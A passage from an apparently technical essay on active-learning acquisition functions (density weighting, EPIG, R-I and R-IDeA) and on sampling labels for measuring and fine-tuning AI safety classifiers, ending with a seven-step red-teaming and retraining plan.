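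The simplest solution is to draw two samples, one for measurement and one for training. With the Neyman allocation, about 4,200 labels measure the overall failure rate as precisely as 10,000 random ones. A developer with a budget for 10,000 labels therefore has about 5,800 left for the training sample, and can fill it with the most informative examples.

### Scores that combine both qualities

Training examples chosen only for informativeness can be a poor guide to ordinary use, so several acquisition functions also score representativeness. An early one is the information density of Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*. It multiplies an example's uncertainty $u(x)$ by its average similarity to the $N$ examples in the pool:

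$$u(x)\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(x,x_i)\right)^{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how much similarity counts. Suppose a garbled message has an uncertainty of 1 bit and an average similarity of 0.1, while an ambiguous question about medicine has an uncertainty of 0.7 bits and an average similarity of 0.4. If we selected by uncertainty alone, we would choose the garbled message. With $\beta=1$, the garbled message scores 0.1 and the medical question scores 0.28, so the question is selected instead.

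*Active Learning in Physics* (2023) recommends density weighting because plain uncertainty sampling tends to choose outliers. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) adds that examples from dense regions better represent the underlying distribution, and describes a variant that raises uncertainty to the power $\beta$ and density to the power $1-\beta$. Both versions have a serious drawback for safety work because a new kind of attack looks like an outlier. If the pool is ordinary traffic, the attack gets a low density score because few users have tried it. The developer can avoid this by scoring attacks and ordinary messages in separate pools. Density scores also depend heavily on how the developer measures similarity, as *Active Deep Learning for Classification of Hyperspectral Images* (2016) points out.

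Another approach is to change what the label should be informative about. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2025), in *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, use a score called EPIG, which measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about predictions on inputs from a target distribution:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[H[y_*\mid x_*]-H[y_*\mid x_*,x,y]\big].$$

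Here $x_*$ is an input that a user might send and $y_*$ is its label. A garbled message scores low because knowing its label helps little in answering other users. This scoring method suits pools with many irrelevant examples, where uncertainty is often highest on those examples.

EPIG still assumes the model is correct, though. For the straight line fitted to a curve, it would again put half the labels at each end, because those labels best reduce uncertainty about predictions across the whole range. It would therefore lead to the same bad line as ordinary expected information gain.

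### R-I and R-IDeA

Tang and colleagues designed two acquisition functions for misspecified models. The first, R-I, stands for representative and informative:

$$\text{R-I}(x)=\mathrm{EIG}(x)\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(S\cup\{x\},\,p)}{\mathrm{MMD}(S,\,p)}\right).$$

$S$ is the set of inputs chosen so far, and MMD is its maximum mean discrepancy from the target distribution. The fraction is below 1 if adding $x$ makes the set more representative and above 1 if it makes the set less representative. The developer sets $\lambda$, and when $\lambda = 0$ the score is ordinary expected information gain.

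For example, suppose input A has an information gain of 1 and would increase the discrepancy by 10%, while input B has a gain of 0.8 and would reduce the discrepancy by 20%. With $\lambda=0.5$, A scores $1\times(1-0.55)=0.45$ and B scores $0.8\times(1-0.4)=0.48$, so the program chooses B. Unlike a density score, R-I accounts for the inputs already chosen, so being typical raises an input's score less when the set already contains a near copy of it.

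The second function, R-IDeA, adds a factor meant to find "de-amplifying" inputs, on which the error from training offsets the error from misspecification:

$$\text{R-IDeA}(x)=\text{R-I}(x)\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{|\hat f(x)-g(x)|-\tau}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the current model, and $g$ is a second model that stands in for the best available one, which nobody knows. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the factor is larger where the two models disagree more. It equals 0.5 when they disagree by exactly $\tau$, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply it rises. The program trains $g$ by minimising

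$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\big(0,\;\tau-|\hat f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\big).$$

The first term makes $g$ fit the labels, and the second penalises it for coming closer than $\tau$ to the current model.

Tang and colleagues compared both functions with random selection and ordinary expected information gain in three simulations. In the first, they fitted a straight line to ten noisy points from a quadratic curve. In the second, the program chose 30 places to measure a signal to locate its two sources, using a model in which the sources had 2.5 times their true strength. In the third, it chose when to take ten blood samples after a drug dose, using a model that wrongly included two different rates at which the drug entered the blood.

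R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three main comparisons, although its inputs were less representative than R-I's. In the second and third simulations, its inputs were less representative than those of the other three methods. Representativeness as measured by MMD therefore did not determine which method worked best.

It is unclear why R-IDeA succeeds. Tang and colleagues' theorem states that a large enough disagreement between $\hat f$ and the best available model guarantees that an input is de-amplifying by their definition. But the factor measures the size of the disagreement and ignores its direction. If the truth is 1, the best available model gives 0 and the trained model gives 10, the disagreement is large, but the product that their definition requires to be positive is $(10-0)(0-1)=-10$. R-IDeA may work for a simpler reason. If two models both roughly fit the data but disagree on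 an input, labeling that input will show that at least one of them is wrong. Query by committee, an older method, uses the same idea.

The results also depended on parameters set by hand. With $\lambda=1$, R-IDeA did worse than random selection in the signal experiment, and with $\lambda=0.25$ it did worse than both random selection and R-I in the drug experiment. The best $\tau$ was 0.5 for the straight line but 10 in one version of the drug experiment. Tang and colleagues leave automatic tuning to future work.

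All three models had only a few parameters, so the experiments are weak evidence about language models. Expected information gain is hard to calculate for a model with billions of parameters, and rare dangers barely change MMD. Choosing a fixed share of the training examples at random gives some of the same protection with less computation. The mixed design did roughly this for the straight line, and the share is the only parameter to tune.

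### A plan for red-teaming and fine-tuning

Nobody seems to have tested the following cycle as a whole, but each step has some support.

1. State the target distribution and the cost of each kind of error. The target might be next month's traffic, including accounts that the logs leave out. Costs affect measurement as well as training. If a failure on a flagged message does ten times as much harm as one on any other message, the best allocation for measuring average harm gives flagged messages 56% of the labels instead of 11%. Otherwise the data mixture sets the trade-off by default, which matters most when the model is misspecified.

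2. Draw the measurement sample first and set it aside. In the running example, this is 4,200 messages chosen at random within each group. Nobody should use their labels to choose training examples, tune a selection rule or direct the red team. Otherwise the test would suffer from the overfitting bias that Farquhar and colleagues describe.

3. Build a pool of training candidates from red-team attempts, flagged traffic and harmless requests that resemble the attacks. Choose most examples by a score and perhaps a fifth at random. The WildJailbreak experiments support including the harmless requests, and the straight-line example supports the random share. The evidence for any particular score is weaker, so the developer should also train a copy on a random sample of the same size, balanced across kinds of harm.

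4. Log each example's selection probability, the version of the model and the number of tries, and keep failed attacks or a known share of them. The random share in step 3 gives every example in the pool some chance of selection, as the weights require. Kaushik and colleagues' experiment is the best reason to keep failed attacks.

5. Choose the weights separately for measurement and training. Measurement always needs them, and in the running example they are about 0.09 for flagged messages and 1.12 for the rest. For training a small filter, weights that combine frequency and harm are a sensible default, since such a model is probably misspecified. For a large language model, it is safer to put the intended emphasis into the mix of examples, because the effect of loss weights can fade during long training.

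6. Retrain the model, then measure it on a new sample of recent traffic. The old labels describe the old model's responses, so they cannot show how the new one behaves, but the old sample can now join the training pool. Suppose training cuts the failure rate on flagged messages from 20% to 5%. The overall rate falls from 0.299% to 0.149%, which is only about two standard errors with 4,200 labels in each round. A developer who needs to detect smaller improvements will have to buy more labels or compare the flagged groups directly.

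7. Attack the updated model and repeat the cycle, keeping earlier attacks in the training set. The 20-round experiment, which did both, supports this step, and keeping old attacks should also guard against the stalling that Shirali and colleagues describe. The model that scores candidates needs updating too. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth got better results when they periodically updated the model's internal representation of the inputs using the labels collected so far. They recommend waiting for at least about 25 new labels between updates, because updating after every label is expensive and can make the choices worse.
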